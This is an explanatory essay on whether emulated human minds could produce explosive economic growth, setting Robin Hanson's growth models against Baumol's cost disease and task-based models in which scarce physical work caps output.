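# Physical bottlenecks and cost disease as limits on growth from emulated workers

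## Emulated workers and the forecast of very fast growth

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run software that models how each kind of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has been asking since the 1990s how emulations would change the economy. He forecasts that world output, which now takes fifteen to twenty years to double, would double every month or so. Many sceptics accept that the technology could work but doubt that growth would be so fast. They argue that an economy full of emulated office workers would still need plumbing, clinical trials and building permits, and that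 whatever stays slow would slow growth in the rest.

### Copying and speeding up a mind

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any internal process, while an emulation produces them by reproducing the same internal causes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in that person's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. The difference matters to employers because much of any job consists of cases that nobody wrote down.

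In a talk on *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a world run by such workers ("ems"), Hanson compares the method to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can study the old program and write a new one that does the same thing, or write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program without understanding it. An em would be a mind moved in the second way. Its owners could start, stop, copy or erase it and change its speed, but they could not usefully edit it.

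Copying matters most for the economy. A copied em has the same memories and skills as the original, and the two diverge only afterwards, so a firm could train one worker and run a million copies. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. An em can also run faster than a human brain if it has enough hardware. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson estimates that cost is roughly proportional to speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, so an em at a thousand times human speed costs about as much as a thousand ems at human speed. The faster em can finish a long chain of reasoning sooner, which helps when each step has to wait for the last, but each subjective hour of its thinking is no cheaper. Hanson therefore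 expects speed alone to add little to growth.

By late 2026, the largest complete wiring map of a brain was that of a male fruit fly, with about 166,000 neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain as still out of reach. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, one of the 2025 report's authors expects the first human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades rather than the next few years.

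### Growth rates, cost shares and substitution

An economy's growth rate is the percentage by which its total output rises in a year. Its doubling time, or how long total output takes to double, is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 45% doubles in about 18 months. Economists who write on this subject call growth of world output "explosive" when it exceeds 30% a year, which means doubling in under three years. Hanson's monthly doubling is far faster. By the same formula, it corresponds to a rate of about 830% a year, and after twelve months the economy would be 4,096 times its starting size.

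A cost share is the fraction of all spending, or of all income, that goes to one task or input. In a competitive economy, it also measures how much total output responds to an increase in that task or input. If plumbing takes 1% of spending, 10% more plumbing raises total output by only about 0.1%.

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Suppose a firm builds pumps using hours of design and hours of assembly, and the price of design halves relative to assembly. With σ equal to 1, the firm uses twice as many design hours for each hour of assembly, and the split of its spending doesn't change. With σ equal to 0.5, it uses only about 1.4 times as many, because extra design is a poor replacement for assembly, so the share of spending that goes to assembly rises although nothing about assembly has changed. With σ equal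 to 2, it uses four times as many and spends a larger share on design. With σ equal to 0, it must use the two inputs in a fixed ratio, so cheaper design saves money without changing how the firm makes a pump.

If σ is 1 and each input has half the cost share, a hundredfold increase in design hours with assembly hours fixed raises output tenfold, and output keeps rising as design hours increase further. If σ is below 1, output can't rise past a limit set by the number of assembly hours. Most of the dispute about emulations is about which of these cases describes a whole economy, with cognitive work (whatever a person can do through a computer) in place of design.

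### Hanson's growth model

Hanson announced a formal model in September 1998, under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and revised it in 2001 as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It begins with a production equation, which turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, including factories, roads, education and training. A is the general level of technology. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to an input. For example, with β at 0.5, doubling K multiplies output by 1.41. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The exponent for labour is lower than the two thirds or so of income that rich countries pay in wages because K includes the skills that much of a wage pays for. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every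 input raises output by only 71%. Hanson chose diminishing returns to keep growth steady and the estimate cautious, and notes that growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns.

Emulations enter through L, which is the sum of human workers and machine workers. One unit of either does the same work.

Three rates come from outside the model. General technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years, a fall of 34.7% a year (0.693 divided by 2). Under steady growth, other capital grows as fast as output, at a rate g. Computers grow faster, at g plus 34.7%, because a constant slice of spending buys more of them each year. Output growth is then the growth of technology plus the growth of each input times its exponent. While all workers are human, that gives

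g = 1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.5 × g + 0.02 × (g + 34.7%)

Collecting the g terms on the left gives 0.48 × g = 2.07%, so g is 4.3% and the economy doubles in 16 years. The world economy has grown at about that rate before.

Then emulations become cheap enough to hire. Labour no longer grows at the rate of human births. It grows like computers, because it now consists of computers, and its exponent joins theirs:

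g = 1% + 0.5 × g + 0.27 × (g + 34.7%)

This leaves 0.23 × g = 10.36%, so g is 45% and the economy doubles in 18 months. Because the rate compounds continuously, output is 57% larger after a year. The em workforce grows even faster, at about 80% a year, and wages fall as quickly as computer prices. Humans could still grow rich if they kept a constant fraction of the capital.

The rows below apply the formula to different inputs. The second and third are Hanson's own cases, and the last two change only how fast computers get cheaper.

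| Case | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers only | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Emulations, Hanson's basic figures | 45% | 18 months |
| Emulations, exponents 20% larger | about 150% | under 6 months |
| Emulations, computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 2.8 years |
| Emulations, computer prices constant | 4.3% | 16 years |

In this model, copying workers gives fast growth because workers now share in the progress of computer hardware. Without that progress, growth returns to an ordinary rate because of the diminishing returns that Hanson built in. The last row shows this, though its match with the first row is a coincidence. Hanson later wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he expected hardware progress to be slower in the coming decades than in past ones. In the third row, by contrast, the exponents sum to 0.92, meaning the economy can make more of almost everything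 that production uses, and growth more than triples.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with accumulated production. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth has no steady rate and accelerates without end. A result that depends on the third decimal place of the exponent is hard to use as a forecast, and Hanson set it aside in favour of the cautious version.

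Two assumptions matter more than any of these numbers. The production equation has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form. Every input keeps the same cost share however scarce or abundant it becomes, so a task that lags behind never takes a growing share of the economy. Hanson's more elaborate version, in which machines take over a range of jobs one after another, keeps the same elasticity between jobs. With plausible-looking figures, machines in that version could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. Hanson does say that jobs strongly complement one another, meaning that doing one job better raises the value of doing the others well. That is true at an elasticity of 1 as well as below it, and it is a much weaker claim than the sceptics' claim that a few scarce jobs can stop the rest.

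Hanson also assumes that an emulation with a well-engineered android body could do every physical task that a human can, so the model has no separate category for physical work. Roofing, nursing and accountancy are all part of L, and ems take them over together. The model also prices em labour like computers, which means that a roofer's android body halves in cost every two years along with the chips. Nothing about motors, gears or batteries makes that likely. Hanson did work out one case in which some jobs stay reserved for humans, which lengthens the doubling time to 27 months, but he justifies it by customers' taste for human service rather than by any difficulty ems would have with manual work.

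The forecast also assumes that new capital of every kind appears instantly and never wears out, and both simplifications make growth look faster. They may be tolerable for an economy that doubles in 18 months, but whether an economy could double in four weeks depends mostly on how long it takes to build a factory.

### The argument from past jumps in growth

Hanson's second argument does not use production equations. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits 54 estimates of world output, going back two million years, with a handful of exponential curves, each with its own constant doubling time. In the round numbers of the IEEE Spectrum article, the hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years, farming populations about every 900 years (some 250 times as fast), and industrial output about every 15 years (60 times as fast again). Each switch took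 less time than the old economy needed to double once. If another such switch happens, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and Hanson concludes that the world economy would take between a week and a month to double.

Dividing 15 years by 60 actually gives three months, and dividing by 250 gives about three weeks. The shorter figures probably come from the 1998 paper, whose preferred fit puts the underlying doubling time of industry at 6.3 years. Applying the past jumps to that figure gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The paper's other fit, which has industry doubling every 15 years, gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on the past jump used. The two fits to the same historical record therefore yield forecasts from nine days to four years. The preferred fit also dates the next era to 1976 or 1996, if industry were to last through as many doublings as hunting or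 farming did.

In the introduction and opening chapters of *The Age of Em*, Hanson himself calls such projections "fantastic predictions" that rest on poorly understood regularities and only a few data points.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models the same history without dividing it into eras. The paper fits world output since 10,000 BCE with an equation in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. In its preferred estimate, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. Extrapolated, the curve reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks, not as a literal forecast. Such curves warrant caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used one to predict that the human population would become infinite on Friday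 13 November 2026.

Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, regards Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but notes that there is no very strong reason for growth eras to follow any pattern. That seems about right. Two past jumps in growth are enough to undercut the view that growth cannot go far above 3% because no living person has seen it do so, but they don't show which tasks would hold back an economy of ems.

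Hanson's 2008 article uses economics to argue that emulations in particular would set off the next jump in growth. It starts from a premise that the sceptics share, that repeatedly improving one part of a complex system brings ever smaller gains to the whole. Energy, transport, construction and farming are each a few percent of a rich economy, so no breakthrough confined to one of them could change the growth rate much. Human labour is the exception, because wages take about two thirds of income and most of the remainder pays for labour indirectly. Hanson argues that replacing human labour would speed up growth for several reasons. Factories would turn out workers faster than families raise them, the cost of a worker would fall with the cost of computing, and heavier use of computers would bring faster improvement in computers. The sceptics and Hanson disagree about whether the work that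 ems could do is one part of the economy among many or nearly all of it.

### From eighteen months to one month

*The Age of Em* estimates that an em economy would double in about a month, perhaps less, which is about eighteen times as fast as the basic growth model predicts. It bases this on the historical pattern and on how long today's factories would need to produce their own mass in goods. Hanson argues that factories can already make machines quickly, but extra machines are of limited use without extra workers, so growth has to wait for better machines. If factories could make workers just as fast, both could grow together, and the pace of growth would depend on how long a factory takes to copy itself. Such growth would rely less on invention than growth does today, and Hanson suggests on Overcoming Bias that about half of it could come from making more ems.

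For the economy to double monthly in Hanson's production equation, with his other figures unchanged, the combined exponent on labour and computers has to rise from 0.27 to about 0.48. Inputs that the economy can make more of, including other capital, would then account for 98% of production instead of 77%, leaving 2% for land, ores and everything else. If that remainder were 5%, the doubling time would be about two and a half months. Besides cheap minds, a monthly doubling therefore requires buildings, power stations and nearly everything else used in production to be quick to copy. The economist Bryan Caplan disputed the monthly figure on Econlib (2016) soon after the book appeared. A reader there defended it, arguing that an em needs only hardware, electricity and real estate, and that a monthly doubling of these "seems perfectly reasonable". That rate is plausible only if people, or ems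 in android bodies, can pour concrete and string cable fast enough.

### How emulations differ from AI as workers

When Hanson wrote the book, he expected emulations to arrive well before conventional human-level AI, which he put two to four centuries away at past rates of progress. That forecast is out of date, since AI systems already do a wide range of cognitive work, while complete brain maps exist for worms and flies but not for humans. Most of the recent evidence on whether slow tasks limit growth therefore comes from AI, and it applies only partly to emulations.

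AI systems and emulations differ mainly in the spread of their abilities. AI systems acquire skills unevenly and may do very well at one task while failing at a similar one, so some of the scarce tasks in an AI economy can be cognitive. A good emulation has no such gaps, because from its first day it can do what the person it copies could do, including judging whether a client is bluffing, calming an angry colleague, or noticing that instructions make no sense. The 2008 article compares human tasks to land, with the tasks at which people most outdo machines on the highest ground, and improving machines to a rising sea. Ordinary automation floods this land gradually, but the arrival of emulations floods a wide plateau at once because they are about as good as people at nearly everything.

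Ems and AI also differ in physical skill. A robot that runs on AI needs a capable body and the knowledge of how to move it. An em modelled on an electrician would already have that knowledge, and would need only a body similar enough to a human one for its old habits to work. But its speed would help little on a building site, because hanging a door takes a body of roughly human size, which moves at roughly human speed. In Hanson's scenario, faster ems have proportionally smaller bodies, and the typical em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, feels at home in one about two millimetres tall.

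Emulations also have a limit on intelligence that AI may not have, because no em is cleverer than the cleverest person scanned. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work, at the level of Olympic medallists and heads of state but still close to the human range. If getting around some obstacle takes more than human intelligence, an AI might manage it where a city of ems would not. Ems could add many more highly able people to a problem, each thinking for subjective centuries in a month of outside time.

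## Baumol's cost disease: why slow-improving work comes to set the pace

Hanson's growth equation holds cost shares fixed, but an older model lets them change. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), William Baumol asked why American cities kept running short of money even when reformers ran them. He answered that cities mostly pay for schools, police, hospitals and inspections, where an hour of work produces about as much as it always did, while wages there rise with the productivity of factories. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease, and doubts about explosive growth from ems or AI usually begin with it.

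### Two sectors and one wage

Baumol sorts work by whether labour is only a means of making the product or is itself what the customer buys. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours went into making it, so the manufacturer can cut those hours year after year. Parents care how much of a teacher's time their child gets, because that time is what they are paying for. Baumol calls work like manufacturing progressive and work like teaching nonprogressive, but treats the difference as one of degree.

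In the model, labour is the only cost. Output per hour grows at a steady rate r in the fast sector and stays constant in the slow one. Both sectors pay the same hourly wage, because workers would otherwise leave the one that paid less. That wage also rises at r.

In the fast sector, the wage and output per hour rise together, so a unit costs the same every year. In the slow sector, the wage rises with no gain in output per hour to offset it, so the cost of a unit grows at rate r without limit. The pace of wage growth affects the general price level, but the cost of the slow good relative to the fast one depends only on productivity.

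The rest depends on how buyers react to the rising price. If they go on spending the same fraction of their money on each good, they buy less and less of the slow good relative to the fast one, no workers change sector, and growth holds up. Hand-worked furniture and large stately houses were going this way, in Baumol's view. But buyers may want the two goods in the same proportions whatever the price. The fast sector then needs ever fewer workers to keep pace, and the others have to move to the slow sector. In that case total output grows at

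r ÷ (1 + K × e^(rt))

Here t is the number of years, and K is the initial number of slow-sector workers per fast-sector worker. The term e^(rt) is the factor by which fast-sector productivity has risen. As it increases, total growth falls towards zero, the slow sector's own growth rate.

### Forty years of 10% and 1%

Slow sectors usually improve a little. Suppose half the workers in an economy write software and half put up buildings, and people want the two in fixed proportions. Output per worker grows by 10% a year in software and by 1% in building. After ten years, output per worker has risen 2.59-fold in software and 1.10-fold in building, so it takes 2.35 builders to keep up with each programmer. Building then employs 70% of workers and, if everyone earns the same wage and labour is the only cost, accounts for 70% of spending. Total growth is the average of the two rates weighted by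 these shares, or 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%.

| Year | Building's share of workers and spending | Total growth | Total output (start = 1) | Price of buildings relative to software (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 70% | 3.7% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 85% | 2.4% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 97% | 1.3% | 2.9 | 30 |

Total growth falls by three quarters only because the sectors' weights change; productivity growth doesn't slow in either one. By year 40 a programmer produces 45 times as much as at the start, but total output is only 2.9 times its starting level. It would have reached only 3.0 times that level if software had needed no labor from the first day. The fast sector can raise total output only by releasing its half of the workforce to build, which doubles output once.

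*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay in The Gradient that collects the sceptics' arguments, uses the same arithmetic in an example. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but does not speed up construction, the economy may only double.

### If buyers switch to the cheap good

Fixed proportions mean an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0. At other values, the ratio of spending on buildings to spending on software changes in proportion to their relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. By year 40, buildings are 30 times as expensive relative to software as they were at the start. If σ is 0.5, the ratio rises from 1 to about 5.5 (the square root of 30), so buildings take 85% of spending. If σ is 2, the ratio falls from 1 to 1/30, so software takes 97%.

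| σ | Building's share of spending, year 40 | Total growth, year 40 | Most that free software could multiply output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 1.3% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 85% | 2.4% | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 58% | 4.7% | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 50% | 5.5% | no limit |
| 2 | 3% | 9.7% | no limit |

So cost disease occurs only if σ is below 1, meaning that buyers may move towards the cheap good, but by proportionally less than its price falls. If σ is just below 1, the effect is barely visible even after forty years. The last column, which is 2 raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 − σ), assumes that workers can move freely between the sectors.

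Buyers sometimes switch completely from a slow-improving product to a substitute. Until the 1950s, telephone lines, radios and early computers depended on vacuum tubes and electromechanical switches, which were bulky, fragile and slow. The transistor did the same job, and electronics firms stopped buying tubes. Manufacturers have since made about 13 sextillion transistors (13 followed by 21 zeros), according to *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024). If radios had needed tubes and transistors in fixed proportions, tubes would have made up nearly the whole cost of a radio. Because transistors could replace tubes, the tubes' failure to improve did not hold electronics back. Baumol conceded something similar about recordings and broadcasts, which are close substitutes for live performance.

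Coey (2025) objects that low growth under cost disease can hide an enormous change in how people live. Growth statistics usually weight each good by its current share of spending, so a good that becomes almost free counts for very little. With σ at 0.5, growth in the software-and-buildings economy falls towards 1% on that measure, but the same output valued at first-year prices ends up growing at about 5.4%. Coey is right that low measured growth and a large change in how people live can occur together, though how much richer people become depends heavily on σ, as the last column shows. With σ at 0, unlimited free software leaves them only twice as well off. Hanson's forecast is about total output, so it fails if growth stalls, even if people live much better.

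### The American record

Farming and manufacturing both improved quickly. Farming's share of output and employment has been falling towards zero, and manufacturing's has been falling in many countries. Aghion, Jones and Jones write in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

William Nordhaus's *Baumol's Diseases* (2006, published in a journal in 2008) tested the model on data for US industries from 1948 to 2001. It compared prices, output, hours and employment in industries with slow and fast productivity growth. The slow industries' relative prices rose and their relative output fell, so buyers did shift towards the cheaper goods, but not enough to stop the slow industries' share of the economy from growing. This change in mix tended to lower overall productivity growth. One would expect this pattern if σ were between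 0 and 1.

Two things complicate this interpretation. People may spend more on services simply because they have grown richer, which would raise the slow industries' share even if σ were 1. Productivity in services is also hard to measure, a problem *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* discusses at some length. If statisticians miss improvements in surgery, surgery looks more stagnant than it is, and its price seems to have risen more than it has.

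Acemoglu and colleagues propose that laggards can slow everyone else through their effect on invention instead of spending. An industry can often improve its product only when several of its inputs improve at about the same time. Carmakers with excellent software and sensors still had to wait for better batteries. To test this, they measured how unevenly productivity grew among the suppliers of each of 462 US manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. They used total factor productivity, which grows when output rises by more than extra labour, capital and materials account for. When the variance in growth among an industry's suppliers was twice as high, the industry's own productivity grew about 0.9 percentage points more slowly. The variance rose over the period, and they estimate that if it had stayed at its 1977–87 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in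 1997–2007 as it did.

The results could reflect a common shock that hit suppliers and customers together. To address this, they used technological trends outside the United States to isolate changes among suppliers, and got similar results. They also found the same pattern in patents, where relative prices should matter less.

Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, question the result. They point out that the productivity data behind it look very different from other series. When they repeated the analysis with better but coarser industry data, uneven innovation among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. They call the idea an intriguing conjecture. The Gradient cites the study as confirmation that uneven innovation has slowed growth, which is too strong for a finding that reverses in better data. If the mechanism is real, it also implies a rebound. In Chicago Booth's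 *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*, the three economists predict "a rapid takeoff in aggregate productivity" once the lagging industries catch up.

Computers are the most striking case, because no other good has become so much cheaper so fast. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that the share of American private business income going to computers, counted as a kind of capital, rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms bought far more computing, but its price fell by more than their purchases grew, which is what a σ below 1 implies. The rise in the 1990s shows that this need not hold every year. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, new uses for machines raise their share while falling prices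 lower it, and in those years the new uses had the larger effect. Jones and Tonetti's data come from a 2024 release, so they leave out much of the recent spending on AI data centres, which could push the share up again.

Meanwhile, American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, its average for 150 years. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that because software is about 2% of the economy, unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer.

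### Nearly free thinking, ordinary building

Suppose emulations arrive in an economy that spends half its money on cognitive work and half on construction and other physical work. The cost of cognitive work halves every two years, as computer prices do in Hanson's basic case, while productivity in physical work rises by 1% a year. If buyers want the two in fixed proportions, total output grows by 18% in the first year and 15% in the second. By the tenth year, growth has fallen to 2.3%, physical work takes 97% of spending, and output is 2.1 times its starting level. Making computers improve twice as fast would make growth slow sooner and add only 3% to output in year ten. With σ at 1, as in Hanson's equation, the same economy would grow at about 20% a year indefinitely.

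The doubling depends on office workers moving into physical jobs, and the gain is much smaller if they can't. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI takes over all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by 19%. A σ of 0.2 would give the same figure if the amount of physical work stayed fixed. A city of ems could design any number of hospitals, but the same number of bricklayers could not build many more of them.

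Baumol's single wage would also become two, one for humans and one for ems. Accountants who lose their jobs to ems would compete for building work and hold down builders' pay for a while. Ems without bodies could not do that work, and their wage would fall with the price of hardware. The relative price of building rises either way, because it depends on the productivity gap between sectors.

Ems would remove one limit on growth that computers left in place. Jones explains the modest effect of computers partly by noting that they can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. An em could make that decision as well as the person it copies. The history of computers is therefore a poor guide to how much cognitive work would remain scarce among ems. It is a better guide to what happens when something that was a small part of total costs becomes nearly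 free.

Construction is a weaker case for permanent cost disease than it looks. Baumol's test is whether labour is merely a means to the product or part of what the customer wants, as a teacher's time with a pupil is. Most people who buy a house care no more about the hours that went into it than people who buy an air conditioner do, so by this test building belongs with manufacturing. If building has improved slowly, the causes lie in tools, sites and rules, which can change. As long as σ stays below 1, an em economy could keep doubling every month only if its physical output kept doubling about as fast. Baumol's argument doesn't rule that out for work in which labour is merely a means.

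Baumol's model also takes growth rates as given, but an em economy would have strong reasons to change them. Coey makes this point about AI, arguing that when one sector grows much faster than the others, the rewards for extending its gains to them become very large, whether by making the slow good more cheaply or by inventing a substitute for it. In the tenth year of the example, a 1% improvement in physical work adds nearly 1% to total output, while a 1% improvement in thinking adds about 0.03%, so almost any em engineer who could choose would work on physical technology such as cranes and concrete.

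## Production in which every task is needed

Baumol divided the economy into a sector where productivity grows quickly and one where it grows slowly. Economists who study automation usually divide it into many tasks, and ask how much total output can grow when productivity rises quickly in most tasks but slowly in a few. They call the slow tasks weak links, because a chain breaks at its weakest link however strong the others are.

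### From a rubber seal to a theory of production

The space shuttle Challenger launched in record cold in January 1986. The cold had made the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, too brittle to hold, and the shuttle exploded although nearly everything else on it worked. According to Conversable Economist, the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of economic development.

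In Kremer's model, a firm makes an item in many steps, each with some chance of being done properly, and the firm's output is proportional to the product of these chances. With twenty steps at 95% each, the firm gets only 36% of what flawless work would yield. If ems did fifteen of the steps perfectly, the figure would rise to 77%, slightly more than double, but ems could do nothing more in those fifteen steps to raise it. Extra workers can't make up for low skill in this model, since a second careless welder does not fix the first one's bad joint. Ems would have an advantage because a firm could put a copy of the same excellent person in every cognitive post.

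Charles Jones published a different version in 2011, and most recent work on AI and growth follows it. Kremer's model measures the quality of each step, and output has a ceiling because no step can be done better than perfectly. If quality could rise without limit, a high score in one step could make up for a low score in another, because the scores are multiplied. The same happens in Hanson's equation. Jones's model instead measures the amount of each task done. It combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, so scarce tasks limit total output even when the abundant ones can grow without limit.

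In lectures, Jones gives larger examples than a rubber ring, such as the supply chains that failed during the Covid-19 pandemic and the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing circuits on chips. Ems would depend on those machines too, since they need chips to run.

### The constant-elasticity formula

If X₁, X₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that an economy completes, and α₁, α₂ and so on measure how important each task is, then output is

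Y = (α₁ × X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂ × X₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Economists call this the constant-elasticity formula because σ stays the same however much of each task there is. When σ is below 1, both exponents are negative. Raising a large number to a negative power gives a small one, so as a task becomes more abundant, its term shrinks towards zero, and the terms for scarce tasks make up nearly all of the sum.

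At a σ of 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and for two tasks the formula becomes

1/Y = α₁/X₁ + α₂/X₂

Suppose each task has a weight of one half and starts at an amount of 1, so that output is also 1. With the second task held at 1, ten times as much of the first raises output to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount raises it past 2. Similarly, a runner who covered the first half of a course instantly would only double their average speed, because they would still have to run the second half at the same pace.

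In the model of Jones and Tonetti, people and machines are still perfect substitutes at any given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. An em can therefore replace a human at drafting contracts, but no number of contract drafters can replace a roofer. The list of tasks is also fixed, so a transistor counts as a better way to perform the old task of switching a current, and a tractor as a better way to till soil. Jones and Tonetti fix the list partly because, with σ below 1, adding a new essential task could easily lower output.

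### Making some tasks infinitely productive

How much would output rise if ems could do a whole group of tasks in unlimited amounts? Let s be the group's cost share. In a competitive economy, a group's cost share equals its terms in the formula divided by the sum of all the terms. The remaining tasks therefore account for 1 − s of the sum. Unlimited output in the first group makes its terms vanish, which leaves the sum at 1 − s times its old value. Raising that to the outer exponent gives the factor by which output rises:

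(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The factor depends only on the cost share, s, and σ. When σ is 0.5, the outer exponent is 1 and the factor is 1/(1 − s). Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when programmers speed up only part of it.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and to all cognitive work. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP, because wages are about two thirds of GDP and they assume that half of wages pay for work a person could do remotely. The table adds cases in which almost everything becomes free.

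| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.007 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.14 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Tasks worth 95% of GDP | 2.7 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| Tasks worth 99% of GDP | 4.6 times | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

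The familiar claim that free software would make Americans 2% richer holds if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's baseline is 0.3, which makes the gain less than 1%. The value of σ hardly matters for software, but for a technology that takes over nearly everything, it determines whether output triples or multiplies by thousands. The case against Hanson therefore depends heavily on the evidence for σ, which economists have mostly drawn from how firms combine labour and machines.

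Jones also describes a chain in which 17 of 20 links become infinitely strong, and says that the effect can be modest. If each link has an equal cost share, output would rise to 2.3 times its original level at a σ of 0.3 and 6.7 times at 0.5, which is modest only in comparison with the infinite improvement in the 17 links.

Most of the gain comes early. At a σ of 0.5, doubling cognitive work would raise output by 20%, and multiplying it by ten would raise output by 43%, out of a maximum gain of 50%.

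The formula also leaves every displaced worker idle. In the earlier economy of programmers and builders, with a σ of 0.5, it therefore gives only a twofold gain from free software, compared with a fourfold gain if the programmers become builders.

### A ceiling for an economy of ems

If ems and their machines took over all tasks except a set worth 5% of GDP that stayed human-only, output could reach 20 times today's level if σ is 0.5, or about 3.6 times if σ is 0.3. American income per person took 150 years to grow about twentyfold at 2% a year. At that rate, a 3.6-fold rise takes about 65 years.

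Hanson's growth rates would reach either ceiling quickly:

| Hanson's forecast | Time to grow 20-fold | Time to grow 3.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model (output doubles every 18 months) | 6.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Exponents 20% larger (doubles in under 6 months) | 2 years | 10 months |
| *The Age of Em* (doubles every month) | 4.3 months | 8 weeks |

These times are only an illustration, because they combine two incompatible models. Hanson's equation has no ceiling, but in an economy with one, growth would slow as output approached it. Suppose the output of tasks that ems perform grows at the rate in Hanson's basic model while the output of human-only tasks stays constant. At a σ of 0.5, total output after six and a half years would be about 10 times its starting level instead of 20, human-only work would take half of all spending, and the growth rate would have fallen by half.

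Even so, growth in that example would stay explosive (above 30% a year) for about five years, and output would rise roughly sevenfold in that time. At a σ of 0.3, the burst would last about two years and output would rise 2.3 times. A small set of human-only tasks can therefore allow a short period of explosive growth, but it prevents output from continuing to double. How much output rises before growth slows depends on σ and the size of the set.

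The ceilings rise if people move into the human-only tasks. Wages are about two thirds of GDP, so if these tasks are worth 5% of GDP and consist purely of labour at average pay, they employ about one worker in thirteen. If everyone else could retrain for them, the ceilings would rise about thirteenfold, to roughly 270 and 48 times today's output. At an 18-month doubling time, that would postpone the limit by only about five and a half years.

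A different correction lowers the ceiling. Jones and Tonetti describe a world in which machines never take over 5% of tasks, but those tasks may account for more than 5% of GDP. They estimate that in 2023 machines performed 81% of tasks in American private business but earned only 42% of income, leaving 58% for the 19% of tasks that people still did. If that 58% is spread evenly across those tasks, 5% of all tasks already accounts for about 15% of income, and the ceilings fall to 6.6 and 2.2 times today's output before anyone changes jobs.

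Their examples of tasks that people may keep for decades are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. They were writing about AI, and the list is shorter for ems, who could negotiate the deal and, given good enough bodies, do the rewiring. The remaining tasks are mostly ones in which families or spectators may want a human.

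Workers who still do scarce tasks would be well paid, and Jones gives radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training them, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and when that part gets cheaper, the rest becomes more valuable. But Uber drivers lose out if self-driving cars do the whole job. The same formula covers both cases, and most desk workers competing with ems would be in the drivers' position, because an em can do all the cognitive parts of a job.

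### A higher level or faster growth

The factors above describe a one-off rise in the level of output. If ems raised output by half over ten years by taking over cognitive work, they would add about four percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. Growth lasts only if productivity in the remaining tasks keeps rising or machines keep taking over more of them.

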